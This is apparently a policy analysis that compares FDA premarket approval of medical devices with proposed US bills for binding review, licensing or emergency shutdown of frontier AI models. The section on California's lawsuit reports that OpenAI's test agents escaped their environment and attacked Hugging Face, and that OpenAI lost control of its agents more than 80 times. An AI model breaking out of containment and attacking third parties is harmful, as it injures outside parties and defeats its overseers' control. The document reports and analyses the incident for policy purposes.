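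The agency can approve the device, deny approval, or send a letter explaining what is preventing approval. The maker can respond to such a letter by amending its application, withdrawing it, or treating the letter as a denial and appealing, according to the Code of Federal Regulations' *FDA Action on a PMA*. Because the maker can treat the letter as a denial, the agency cannot avoid an appeal by endlessly inviting the maker to try again.

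The U.S. Code's *Judicial review* requires every order to state its reasons and their basis in the record. Staff must also summarise the scientific reasoning behind a significant decision, including any serious disagreements, and give the maker a copy on request. The FDA publishes a separate summary of the evidence for devices it approves. The Supreme Court took the survival figure for the children's heart pump from one of these summaries.

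After the FDA denies approval, the maker has 30 days to ask for a formal hearing or a review by a new committee of outside experts. If it loses again, it can go to a federal appeals court, which will uphold the decision only if substantial evidence supports it. Other interested people, such as a patients' group, can use the same procedure to challenge an approval as too lenient. Such a group would have no approval to challenge under the AI laws of the European Union, California and New York.

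The FDA must withdraw approval if it finds that a device is unsafe or that the application contained an important false statement. It must first notify the maker and offer an informal hearing. It can suspend approval sooner if continued sales would probably cause death or serious harm. The Code of Federal Regulations (2015) defines this probability as "more likely than not". The maker gets a chance to be heard even before a suspension, whereas Anthropic got no such chance before the export-control letter of June 2026.

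### Advice before the application

A device maker can ask the FDA for advice long before it applies to market a device. In a pre-submission, it sends specific questions, such as how to test the device's cybersecurity, and receives written feedback, followed by a meeting if it wants one. FDA's *Requests for Feedback and Meetings for Medical Device Submissions* (2025) calls this process "entirely voluntary". The agency keeps even the existence of a request confidential, as far as freedom-of-information law allows.

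The maker can reject the FDA's advice, but should explain why if it later applies for approval. The FDA can also raise new objections after giving encouraging feedback. In a pre-submission, officials will discuss a plan for testing a device but will not review the results. CAISI's work with AI developers goes further in this respect because its testers examine the model itself.

A device maker that thinks the advice is wrong can still apply for approval and get a decision that includes reasons and can be appealed. OpenAI had no such option when officials asked it to limit GPT-5.6.

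Since 1997, a statute has made the results of two kinds of meeting binding on the agency, as the FDA (2001) explains:

- In a determination meeting, officials decide what type of evidence the maker needs to show that its device works. They can depart from this decision only if keeping to it could harm public health.
- In an agreement meeting, the maker and the agency settle the main features of a study, such as its size and what counts as success. The FDA can change the agreement only with the maker's written consent or because of a substantial scientific issue, and in the latter case it must first offer the maker a meeting.

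Either commitment lapses if the maker significantly changes the device or the study.

Section 360e also lets a device maker propose a complete testing plan, called a product development protocol. The FDA has 120 days to accept or reject it, and the statute makes that decision final agency action, which a court can review. If the maker carries out the plan and gets the required results, the FDA's declaration that the protocol is complete counts as premarket approval. An AI law could similarly let a developer and an agency agree on the tests for a model before training ends.

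### A heart valve from first question to decision

A hypothetical company designs a heart valve from a new plastic. In a 2027 pre-submission, it asks FDA staff whether following 300 patients for one year would be enough. They prefer two years. The company could run the shorter study and defend it later, but it asks for an agreement meeting, where the two sides settle on 18 months.

The agreement protects the company if the staff later decide they want two years after all. But the FDA can reopen it if valves made of a similar plastic start to crack after 20 months in other patients, because that is a substantial scientific issue.

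The company applies on 1 March 2030. The FDA checks by 16 March that the application is complete and meets the company by 9 June. The statutory deadline for a decision is 28 August, but the valve's material is new, so a panel considers the application and the target date becomes 15 January 2031. If the FDA denies approval that day, the company has until 14 February to seek review. If the FDA approves the valve, the company must make it as approved and get further permission for any change that affects safety, such as using a thinner plastic.

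For a medical device, nearly four years pass between the company's first question to the regulator and the decision, mostly because the company has to recruit and follow patients. AI testers don't have to wait for patients, so they could finish much sooner.

### How the form of review changes liability

Approval also affects who pays when a device injures someone. Medtronic's Evergreen balloon catheter, which doctors use to widen blocked arteries, received premarket approval in 1994. In 1996 a doctor used one on Charles Riegel, although the label advised against using it in arteries like his. The doctor inflated the balloon to ten atmospheres, two above the limit on the label, and it burst. Riegel needed life support and emergency bypass surgery. He and his wife sued under New York law, claiming that the catheter's design, labelling and manufacture were defective.

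The 1976 law prevents states from imposing device safety requirements that are "different from, or in addition to" the federal ones. In *Riegel*, the U.S. Supreme Court held that approval creates federal requirements for a particular device, because the maker can make almost no changes to the approved design. A jury verdict against that design would impose a conflicting state requirement. The 8–1 ruling barred claims over design, testing, labelling and several other matters, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Riegel v. Medtronic, Inc*. Patients can still sue a maker for breaking the FDA's rules.

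Justice Scalia wrote for the majority that a jury sees the patient that a device injured but not the patients it helped. Justice Ginsburg dissented, writing that Congress had passed the law to protect patients and that the law gave them no federal compensation to replace the state claims they had lost. She quoted a former FDA chief counsel who had written that even thorough regulation may miss a device's problems.

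The result is usually different for devices that enter the market through 510(k) clearance, a lighter review in which the maker only has to show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale. Medtronic obtained this clearance for a pacemaker lead in 1982. Lora Lohr received one of the leads in 1987, and three years later her pacemaker failed, so she needed emergency surgery. In *Medtronic, Inc. v. Lohr* (1996), the U.S. Supreme Court let her suit proceed because the FDA had compared the lead with older products and never formally reviewed its design for safety.

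The review hours and the number of devices in the table below come from the two Supreme Court opinions. The costs come from the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, and date from the 1990s or earlier.

| | Premarket approval | Clearance |
|---|---|---|
| What the FDA examines | Safety and effectiveness | Equivalence to an earlier device |
| Average review in the 1980s | 1,200 hours | 20 hours |
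| Cost to the maker | $111,000 to $828,000 | $50 to $2,000 |
| Devices in 2005 | 32 | 3,148 |
| State-law claims over design | Mostly barred | Generally allowed |

The FDA warned Medtronic in its clearance letter that the letter did not "denote official FDA approval". Advertising the lead as approved would have broken the law. By contrast, Executive Order 14409 does not stop a developer or a Commerce Secretary from describing a voluntary AI review as approval.

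Such a review would probably protect a developer from lawsuits even less than clearance protects a device maker. CAISI's announced agreements set no pass mark and do not require a developer to keep a model as it was during testing. More importantly, Congress has not passed a law that says a federal AI review displaces state claims. The protection in *Riegel* depended on such a clause as well as on the thorough review. (Some of the AI bills now before Congress address liability directly.)

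A developer could still use the review as evidence that it took care, for example by showing a jury that it gave officials early access and fixed the flaws they found. But if testers had warned the developer about a flaw and it released the model anyway, an injured person could use records of the review to show that the developer knew of the danger.

### California's suit against OpenAI

California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over its agents' attack on Hugging Face. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in an environment they could escape, and that it had deliberately left out or removed safeguards that its public models have. According to the complaint, OpenAI missed signs of trouble in the weeks before the attack and admitted losing control of its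 agents more than 80 times during testing.

The complaint relies on California's general laws against public nuisance and unfair business practices. It accuses OpenAI of unsafe testing and of misleading the public by promising secure test environments and close monitoring. Bonta called the attack "entirely foreseeable", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

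OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the company had published a technical report, commissioned an independent one and strengthened its safeguards. In The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026), he objected that the suit singled out OpenAI over a problem "identified by every major AI lab". No court has yet tested the allegations.

Voluntary government testing would probably not defeat this lawsuit. The agents ran on experimental models, so a favourable test of a model that OpenAI later released would prove little about how the company had contained the agents. Such a test also would not show whether OpenAI's promises about monitoring were true. If officials had told the company before July that its models were good at hacking, California could use the warning to argue that the attack was foreseeable. OpenAI would benefit most if government testers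 had examined the test environment itself and found it secure.

Even a licensing law modelled on premarket approval might not have helped OpenAI. The experimental models would have had no licence, so the company could not have argued that a state was challenging an approved design. The claim about misleading promises might survive even if the models had been licensed. Under an FDA regulation, general state laws on unfair trade practices can still apply to devices, although the Supreme Court was not convinced by the agency's explanation of where that exception ends.

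Under device law, a maker normally needs the FDA's permission before it tests a high-risk device on patients, and this is separate from the final approval of the device. The FDA makes the final decision on whether a study is risky enough to need permission. An AI law that copied only the final approval would not require permission for dangerous tests, and the Hugging Face attack happened during testing.

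### Where the comparison breaks down

The FDA can assess whether a device works because the maker has to say what it is for. FDA's *PMA Application Contents* calls for valid scientific evidence that the device is safe and effective for its "intended use". With a heart valve, researchers can count how many patients are alive after a year. A general-purpose model may write poems, diagnose rashes and search for software flaws, so no single result can show that it is effective.

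A label would also do little to make a model safer, because criminals would ignore it. The FDA judges a device by its labelled use, even though a doctor may ignore the label, as Riegel's did. But deliberate misuse is one of the main reasons to review AI models. The victims may also be strangers who never chose to use the model, whereas a patient can usually discuss a device's risks with a doctor.

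An AI law would therefore need a narrower standard than "safe and effective". It could require a model's safeguards to reliably prevent people from getting help with specified cyberattacks or weapons. Even this is harder to prove than a valve's survival rate, because testers can show that safeguards fail, but if they don't get past them, they may only have missed the right prompt.

Frequent changes are also a serious problem for device regulators. A change that affects safety or effectiveness normally requires a supplementary application, which can take 135 days to review. One study that Drugwatch describes found an average of 50 approved supplements for each approved implantable heart device. The FDA coped partly by requiring less evidence, accepting most new models without new clinical data.

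In 2022 Congress gave the FDA a better tool, the predetermined change control plan. A device maker describes the changes it expects to make, and if the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can carry them out without another application. An AI agency could similarly approve later updates in advance, as long as they stay below a set score on a hacking test. A version that reached that score would need a new review. This would suit AI fairly well because nobody would have to predict the new model's abilities, though someone would still have to test each update thoroughly.

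### The costs of approval

Congress expected the FDA to review high-risk devices fairly quickly, but the agency could not keep up. According to a 1983 House report cited in *Lohr*, nearly 1,000 of about 1,100 Class III devices introduced since 1976 had reached the market through clearance. Because clearance was based on equivalence to an older device, a cleared device could be as unsafe as the one it was compared with.

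An overworked AI regulator would also be tempted to approve models because they resemble existing ones. Anthropic made a similar argument in June 2026, when it said that other public models could find the same software flaws as Fable 5. Such similarity is a good reason to treat competitors equally, but it doesn't show that any of the models is safe.

The FDA also depends on the device makers it regulates for fees that help fund its reviews. It negotiates performance goals with the industry as part of the fee programme. In the 2017 and 2022 agreements, these included targets for how quickly it answers pre-submissions. Under section 360e, if the FDA loses its authority to collect fees, it no longer has to review finished parts of an application early.

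None of this proves that the fees make the FDA lenient, and the fees pay for reviewers whom Congress might not fund. But the FDA collects fees from a large industry, whereas an AI agency would collect most of its fees from a handful of frontier developers and would find it hard to make decisions that upset any of them.

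## Proposals in Congress for a binding review

By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward four bills that would let the government stop a frontier model, including one that would require approval before release. None had become law, and Congress has not given any agency the kind of power over AI models that the FDA has over medical devices.

The forerunner of these bills is S. 5616, the Senate's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*. Mitt Romney, a Utah Republican, and four other senators introduced it on 19 December 2024. It would have set up an office in the Commerce Department to review whether the most powerful models could help with biological, chemical, nuclear or cyber weapons. The bill lapsed two weeks later, when that Congress ended. The current bills will also lapse, and have to be reintroduced, unless Congress passes them before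 3 January 2027.

Attitudes in Congress to state AI laws have changed quickly. As late as September 2026, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would have let the federal government block unsafe models but also overridden state AI laws, according to a Reuters report relayed in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). By December, the three most comprehensive bills all left stronger state laws in place, as Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) pointed out in *The strongest AI bills yet*, published in the newsletter Transformer.

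### Four ways to stop a model

Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December in a release that Targeted News Service carried. Hashim and colleagues describe it as a full licensing regime, in which a developer needs approval before releasing an advanced model. Private "independent verification organisations" would check the models. They think the bill would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach. In their comparison, they mention neither a deadline for the decision nor an appeal. Those two details would largely determine whether MONITOR worked more like American device approval or China's filing system.

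The SAFE AI Act would go further by placing government evaluators inside AI companies to test each model before the company released it or used it internally. Representatives Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, released an outline of the bill on 19 November, and a discussion draft followed. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block the release of one that seemed unacceptably dangerous. CAISI could also limit how fast a developer increases its models' capabilities, which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research.

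The SAFE draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Hugging Face is the obvious example of a company this would help. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, adds that the bill would impose civil penalties and provide "due process", which could mean anything from a letter of reply to a full hearing.

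A narrower bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, came from Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that companies would have to be able to stop their systems and would have 15 days to report a serious incident. It also reports that Homeland Security, after consulting the Commerce Department and intelligence agencies, could tell a company to slow its system or switch it off, and that a company that defied an emergency order would risk a penalty of $20 million a day.

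Lieu and Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, but the bill probably would not have applied to that attack. It covers an incident only if it happens outside structured testing and involves a system the company offers to others. OpenAI's agents broke out of a test, and at least one of the models involved was unreleased.

The FRONTIER Act relies on private verifiers, as MONITOR does, but it would not require approval before release. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it on 23 July with four cosponsors from both parties, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. Trahan announced a revised version in November. It turned the bill's limits on state law into a federal minimum and added a category of catastrophic risk for recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI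 (Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *Policy can still work on short timelines*). Obernolte has not formally joined the new version.

| | MONITOR | FRONTIER | SAFE AI draft | AI Kill Switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Advanced models | Trained with more than 10^26 operations | Frontier models | Over $100 million in computing; at least $500 million in yearly revenue if offered to others |
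| Who checks them | Licensed private verifiers | Licensed private verifiers | Government evaluators | Companies report incidents to Homeland Security |
| Standard | Evaluations set up by a Commerce regulator | Expected benefits must outweigh catastrophic risk | Government safety standards | Company must be able to shut the system down |
| Power to stop a model | No release without approval | Emergency order from the Commerce Secretary | Commerce Secretary can block release or order an emergency halt | Homeland Security can order a slowdown or shutdown |
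| Status in early December | Introduced | July version in committee; revision announced | Discussion draft | In committee |

### How an emergency order would work

The July version of the FRONTIER Act sets out the most detailed procedure for stopping a model. Broadband Breakfast noted on 26 November that Trahan had published a summary of her revision but no bill text, so some of the July details may change.

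The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) puts heavier duties on bigger companies:

- Anyone who trains a frontier model must publish a report on its abilities and risks by the time of release, and must report critical safety incidents.
- A company with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years must also publish a safety framework, follow it and pay for an annual audit.
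- A company with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years must also hire a licensed verifier to assess its safeguards continuously.

The verifier asks whether the safeguards are good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. The threshold for a catastrophe is the same as in California's SB 53. As in FDA device reviews, expected benefits can outweigh serious risks, so an optimistic verifier could pass a very dangerous model because it might help cure cancer.

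If the verifier concludes that a catastrophic risk is imminent, it must tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary can then suspend or restrict the model, including its use inside the company. The Secretary can also act without a verifier's warning. He must consult the new Under Secretary for AI Security but need not follow the Under Secretary's advice.

Suppose the Secretary serves a provisional order on 1 March. Normally he should first have warned the developer and given it a chance to fix the problem, but he can skip this if he explains in writing why the danger is too urgent to wait. The developer has until 11 March to ask for a hearing. If it asks on the last day, the Secretary must decide by 10 April. At the hearing, he has to justify the order and show the developer all the information he relied on.

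The provisional order expires by 15 April. If the Secretary wants to keep the restriction, he must issue a final order with a written finding and the facts behind it. That order would last until 14 July at most, and he could renew it only after a new finding based on the facts at the time. Violations of either kind of order carry penalties of up to $10 million a day, and up to ten years in prison if they are wilful.

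The developer can challenge a final order in the federal trial court in Washington, which must set a timetable within ten days of the lawsuit. The developer generally cannot challenge a provisional order, because under the bill it is not final agency action.

So under the bill, the Secretary could have imposed the June 2026 restrictions on Anthropic's models, which lasted less than three weeks, without court review. Anthropic would still have been better off, because Lutnick would have had to describe the danger, state the conditions for lifting the order, and send a copy to Congress within three days. The public might have learned less, since the bill requires publication of final orders and rescissions but not of provisional orders.

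The most unusual clause makes this procedure the "exclusive means" by which any federal official, including the President, may restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. The clause covers any action whose purpose or effect is to limit a release, which might include a phone call like the one Lutnick made to OpenAI about GPT-5.6. It also lets the developer sue. But it applies only if imminent catastrophic risk is a substantial part of the reason for the action. In June Lutnick cited possible use by foreign military intelligence, and a future Secretary could keep using export controls by giving a similar reason.

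Another gap in the bill is that the Under Secretary may raise the threshold of 10^26 operations but not lower it. If developers learn to train dangerous models with less computing power, only Congress can bring those models under the law.

A person injured by a model could still sue its developer, because the bill preserves generally applicable state law. For the same reason, the bill would not bar California's nuisance case against OpenAI. The verifiers would be immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless the victim could prove wilful misconduct that caused death or serious physical injury.

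### Clear powers for the agency

Any of these bills would help the government satisfy the major questions doctrine of *West Virginia v. EPA*, which requires clear authority from Congress. The FRONTIER Act seems about as clear as Congress could be, since it would let the Secretary suspend a model's "development, deployment, or internal use".

*Loper Bright* would still matter, because judges would decide for themselves what many of the law's words mean. The July bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one, which adds little to the word "imminent". If testers found that a model could help a skilled group build a weapon in about eight months, the Secretary would call the risk impending, and the developer would argue in court that eight months is too long for that. Congress could avoid some of this litigation by giving a time frame or by expressly leaving the judgement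 to the Secretary.

Private verifiers raise another question about delegation. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld a telephone subsidy programme in which a private company calculated the charges, partly because the Federal Communications Commission kept the final decision. FRONTIER looks safe under that reasoning, since a verifier can only refer a model to the Secretary. MONITOR would be easier to defend if the regulator made the final decision on each release and treated a verifier's report as evidence.

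### Weights and answers as speech

A company could also challenge an order under the First Amendment. It would first have to show that the government was restricting speech, and courts have not settled whether releasing a model counts as speech.

The free-speech argument is easiest to make for open weights, because the developer publishes them. The government's best precedent is *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), about a website that posted a program for unlocking copy-protected DVDs. A federal appeals court in New York accepted that computer code can be speech but upheld an order against posting the program, because the order targeted what the code did when run. Model weights are even less like ordinary speech than that program was, because a programmer can read source code but nobody can learn much by reading billions of numbers.

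A model's answers look more like speech, and users have their own right to receive information. But nobody at the company chooses the words of a particular answer. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined to hold, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, that a chatbot's output was speech.

The reason for an order might matter more than whether it concerns weights or answers. If the Secretary stops an AI agent because it breaks into computers, he is restricting conduct, and the First Amendment gives the developer little protection. But an order that stops a model because it explains how to make a nerve agent would depend on the content of the model's answers. The July bill covers both dangers, listing cyberattacks without human oversight and assistance with weapons "that is not publicly available".

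### The *Freedman* safeguards

If an order does restrict speech because of its content, the leading case on procedure is *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965). Maryland required cinemas to submit every film to a board of censors. Ronald Freedman showed a film in Baltimore without submitting it, and the state convicted him even though it conceded that the board would have approved the film. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed the conviction. It pointed to an earlier Maryland case in which a film had waited four months for a first court ruling and six for final clearance.

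The Court required three safeguards for a system of this kind:

1. The censor must go to court and prove that the film is unprotected.
2. Any restraint before the court rules must be brief and do no more than preserve the status quo.
3. The court must decide promptly.

The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders would not meet all of these safeguards. The Secretary has to justify the order at his own hearing, but the developer has to start the court case and show that the order is arbitrary or unlawful, which reverses the burden in *Freedman*. The 45 days without ordinary court review are also a problem. In 1971 the Supreme Court upheld a customs law on obscene photographs only by reading into it a duty to start court proceedings within 14 days and finish them within 60. The bill comes closer to meeting the last safeguard because it requires courts to give these cases priority, although it sets no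 date for a decision.

The bill still lets courts hear claims that the section itself, or the Secretary's authority under the Act, violates the Constitution. A developer that accepts the law in general but thinks one order suppresses its speech may not qualify for that exception until the order becomes final.

The government would argue that *Freedman* does not apply. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), the Court did not require the *Freedman* procedures for park permits, because the city issued them without regard to what applicants planned to say. The Court required only adequate standards and effective court review. An order that stopped an autonomous hacking agent would probably pass this easier test, although a judge might still ask whether review that begins after 45 days is effective.

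A small amendment would remove most of the doubt. The Secretary could still act at once, but would have to ask a judge to confirm the provisional order within 14 days. In a real emergency this would barely hinder the government, because the model would stay offline while the judge considered the evidence.

The same problem is more serious with licensing under MONITOR, because a model stays off the market even if the regulator does nothing, whereas FRONTIER restricts a model only after the Secretary signs a decision. If a court treated MONITOR as a restriction on content, the bill would need a short deadline and quick access to a judge.

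### The case for a binding power

Supporters of a binding review argue that competition gives even developers that want to be careful a reason to rush, because a company that delays a model for safety may lose customers to one that doesn't. Schiff made this argument in October, when he said that "too much of a collective action problem" made self-policing inadequate, according to MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight*. A legal duty would reduce this disadvantage because competitors would have to wait too.

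Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an outline for legislation on 30 November. As Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports, it includes:

- risk assessments before a company trains an advanced model or uses it internally;
- independent tests, with government authority to block unsafe models;
- outside evaluators who have the same kind of access as employees;
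- a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model can help build its successor.

Amodei's proposal is more credible because it would burden his own business, though since June Anthropic has also had an obvious interest in replacing private letters with a statute. The Center for American Progress, which does not sell models, also wants Congress to create a power to block dangerous models and to attach safeguards to that power.

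OpenAI once openly advocated licensing for powerful frontier models, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. The company's more recent federal blueprint instead supports mandatory evaluations, with private assessors and liability for severe harm. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises the blueprint for leaving difficult questions unresolved. A testing requirement will bind developers only as far as CAISI has the staff and tools to keep up with every release, and the blueprint states liability only as a principle, without defining a standard.

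Some politicians think even Amodei's plan is too weak. Representative Greg Casar of Texas responded that "we must ban AI too powerful for humans to control", and he and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to do so. They object that a review depends on someone being able to tell whether a superintelligent system is safe. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which supports mandatory audits, concedes part of this. She said oversight gets harder as models become more powerful, according to the Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

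### The case against licensing

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, and the R Street Institute, which favours limited government, object to licensing. The best argument against licensing is that a regulator will be too cautious, because it gets blamed for approving a dangerous model but seldom for delaying a useful one. If a model comes out six months late, nobody can identify the patients who would have benefited from it in that time. Existing laws on fraud, hacking and negligence already punish harm after it happens, without requiring officials to predict what a new technology will do.

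Cato also judges the current informal system worse than a formal one, though it opposes both. A licensing agency has to give reasons and can lose in court, while a developer that yields to a phone call may get no explanation and has no ruling to appeal to. Cato and the Center for American Progress both object to what happened in June, but Cato would rather the government had no such power, and the Center would write the power into law.

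The administration prefers voluntary cooperation. Trump has repeatedly rejected new AI regulation and, according to the AP report, sees the industry as vital to global competition and the stock market. CAISI's agreements show that voluntary arrangements can be made and changed quickly. But the administration has used export controls against a company that apparently refused a request, which is some evidence that officials do not find voluntary cooperation sufficient in an emergency.

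### Speed

Opponents are right that formal review can be slow. Device approvals and China's chatbot filings usually take months, but the informal review of GPT-5.6 delayed its launch by less than two weeks.

How much a binding review would delay releases depends on the kind of review. An emergency power like FRONTIER's would cause a delay only when the Secretary used it. Routine approval would delay every covered model, and the length of the delay would depend mainly on how many testers the government could hire. On its present budget, CAISI would struggle to examine every frontier release closely. The bills that rely on private verifiers avoid some of this problem, but only if enough qualified verifiers exist.

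A leading company also seems able to bear a delay of several weeks. Amodei said that Anthropic had voluntarily postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment.

Congress's slowness is a bigger problem. According to Hashim and colleagues, the SAFE draft would give the Commerce Secretary emergency powers almost immediately, but most of its other measures would take effect only after 18 months. If Congress passed it next summer, the routine tests would begin around the end of 2028. An agency could start sooner with interim rules, or Congress could require companies to continue their current CAISI tests until the new system was ready.

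### Capture by large companies

Licensing can protect established companies from newcomers that cannot afford the lawyers and testers it requires. OpenAI and Anthropic support binding rules, so it is natural to suspect that they want this protection.

The thresholds in the bills partly address the worry that binding review would burden start-ups. FRONTIER's most expensive duties, including the requirement for a full-time verifier, apply only to companies with more than $5 billion in revenue, and the Kill Switch Act also exempts systems that earn their operators less than $500 million a year from customers. But a start-up's duties under FRONTIER are not always clear. The bill counts the computing power used for the original training together with later fine-tuning, so a small company that adapts a huge open-weight model might have to publish the same risk report as the original developer.

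A more serious danger is that labs could influence the people who check them. The Institute for Security and Technology counts roughly five frontier labs. Verifiers would compete for these labs' contracts, and any lab could switch verifiers after a harsh report. The institute suggests that with so few labs, government assessment could be faster and more independent.

The Foundation for American Innovation, which supports the FRONTIER Act, sees private verifiers as an advantage because they can update their methods without waiting for Congress and bring in specialists whom the Commerce Department might not be able to hire. The July bill gives verifiers a reason to be strict. The Under Secretary must revoke a verifier's licence if the models it approved lack adequate safeguards, unless the verifier had identified the problem and recommended a sufficient fix. This penalty might work well if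 there were many verifiers, but if only two or three existed, revoking one licence could leave several labs without an assessor, and an Under Secretary would hesitate to do it.

Trade associations worry about what verifiers will see. Patrick Hedger of NetChoice, a technology industry group, said the audits and data-sharing in the June draft that grew into FRONTIER could put trade secrets at risk (Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*). The July text allows companies to black out trade secrets in public reports and exempts the full reports from freedom-of-information requests. These provisions protect companies fairly well but make the verifier's work harder for others to check.

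### Arbitrary use

The best reason to distrust a blocking power is that it could be abused for political ends, and this applies to every version of the power. In three of the four bills, the Commerce Secretary or a regulator in his department would hold it, and the current Secretary restricted Anthropic's models by private letter. A statute would not make him less inclined to favour a company he liked.

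A binding review would make favouritism easier to prove. Under the July FRONTIER text, a developer could compare the Secretary's finding about its model with published final orders against others, and challenge in court any difference in the treatment of similar models. Anthropic won against the Pentagon partly because the government's written justification did not match its conduct. Companies that comply with informal requests don't build up a written record of this kind.

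A statute also makes the power permanent and respectable. Courts might have struck down the June controls, and a future administration could have dropped the practice. Once Congress has authorised emergency orders, officials may use them more often. FRONTIER's expiry dates and its requirement to report to Congress every six months partly guard against this.

### Chinese competition

The competitive argument is that Chinese developers will overtake American companies if the US government slows those companies down. Amodei takes this argument seriously enough to oppose a pause, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first.

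The evidence is mixed. One Chinese laboratory's share price jumped after the June controls, which suggests that investors expected customers to switch. But the investors were reacting to the sudden worldwide shutdown of a product people already used, and a predictable review before launch would probably alarm customers less. China's own de facto licensing of chatbots has evidently not stopped its developers from catching up on cybersecurity. That review has no dedicated test of hacking ability, however, so it is weak evidence of how a thorough safety review would affect frontier releases.

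Blocking an American model also does less for security if a similar Chinese one is free to download. On paper, FRONTIER covers foreign developers that do business with the United States, but the Secretary could not recall weights from computers in China. A blocking power is most useful when an American company's model has a dangerous ability that no other model has yet, and that lead may last only months.

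*A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, by the podcaster Rob Wiblin, argues that China may already be able to steal model weights from American companies. If so, faster American progress also speeds up China to some extent, which complicates the argument for speed. Rules that made companies secure their weights before training more powerful models would slow them down but could widen their lead, and Wiblin thinks members of both parties would support such rules.

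### The votes

The November elections improved the prospects for these bills. Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). An exit poll cited in Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) found that AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor for 56% of voters. Lieu, who is about to join the House Democratic leadership, wants to pass the Kill Switch Act before the current Congress ends.

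Getting past a Senate filibuster takes 60 votes, so if all the Democrats vote together, they need four Republicans. Wiblin thinks this is probably achievable for an AI bill. Overriding a veto would take 67 senators and 290 representatives, including at least 11 Republicans in the Senate and about 31 in the House. Trump opposes binding rules, and only one Republican has put her name to the SAFE draft.

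Committees may also slow the bills. According to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), the House Science Committee approved 11 related AI bills in the summer, but none had reached the floor by mid-September. FRONTIER went to the Energy and Commerce Committee instead, and Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November. Some incoming committee leaders oppose a special panel on AI because it would take over part of their work.

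Supporters could instead attach a measure to a bill that Congress has to pass, such as the annual defence bill, which presidents are reluctant to veto. A short emergency power, such as the Kill Switch Act or FRONTIER's emergency orders, would fit into such a bill more easily than a licensing system. Negotiators rushing to finish the bill might drop the hearings and expiry dates, however.
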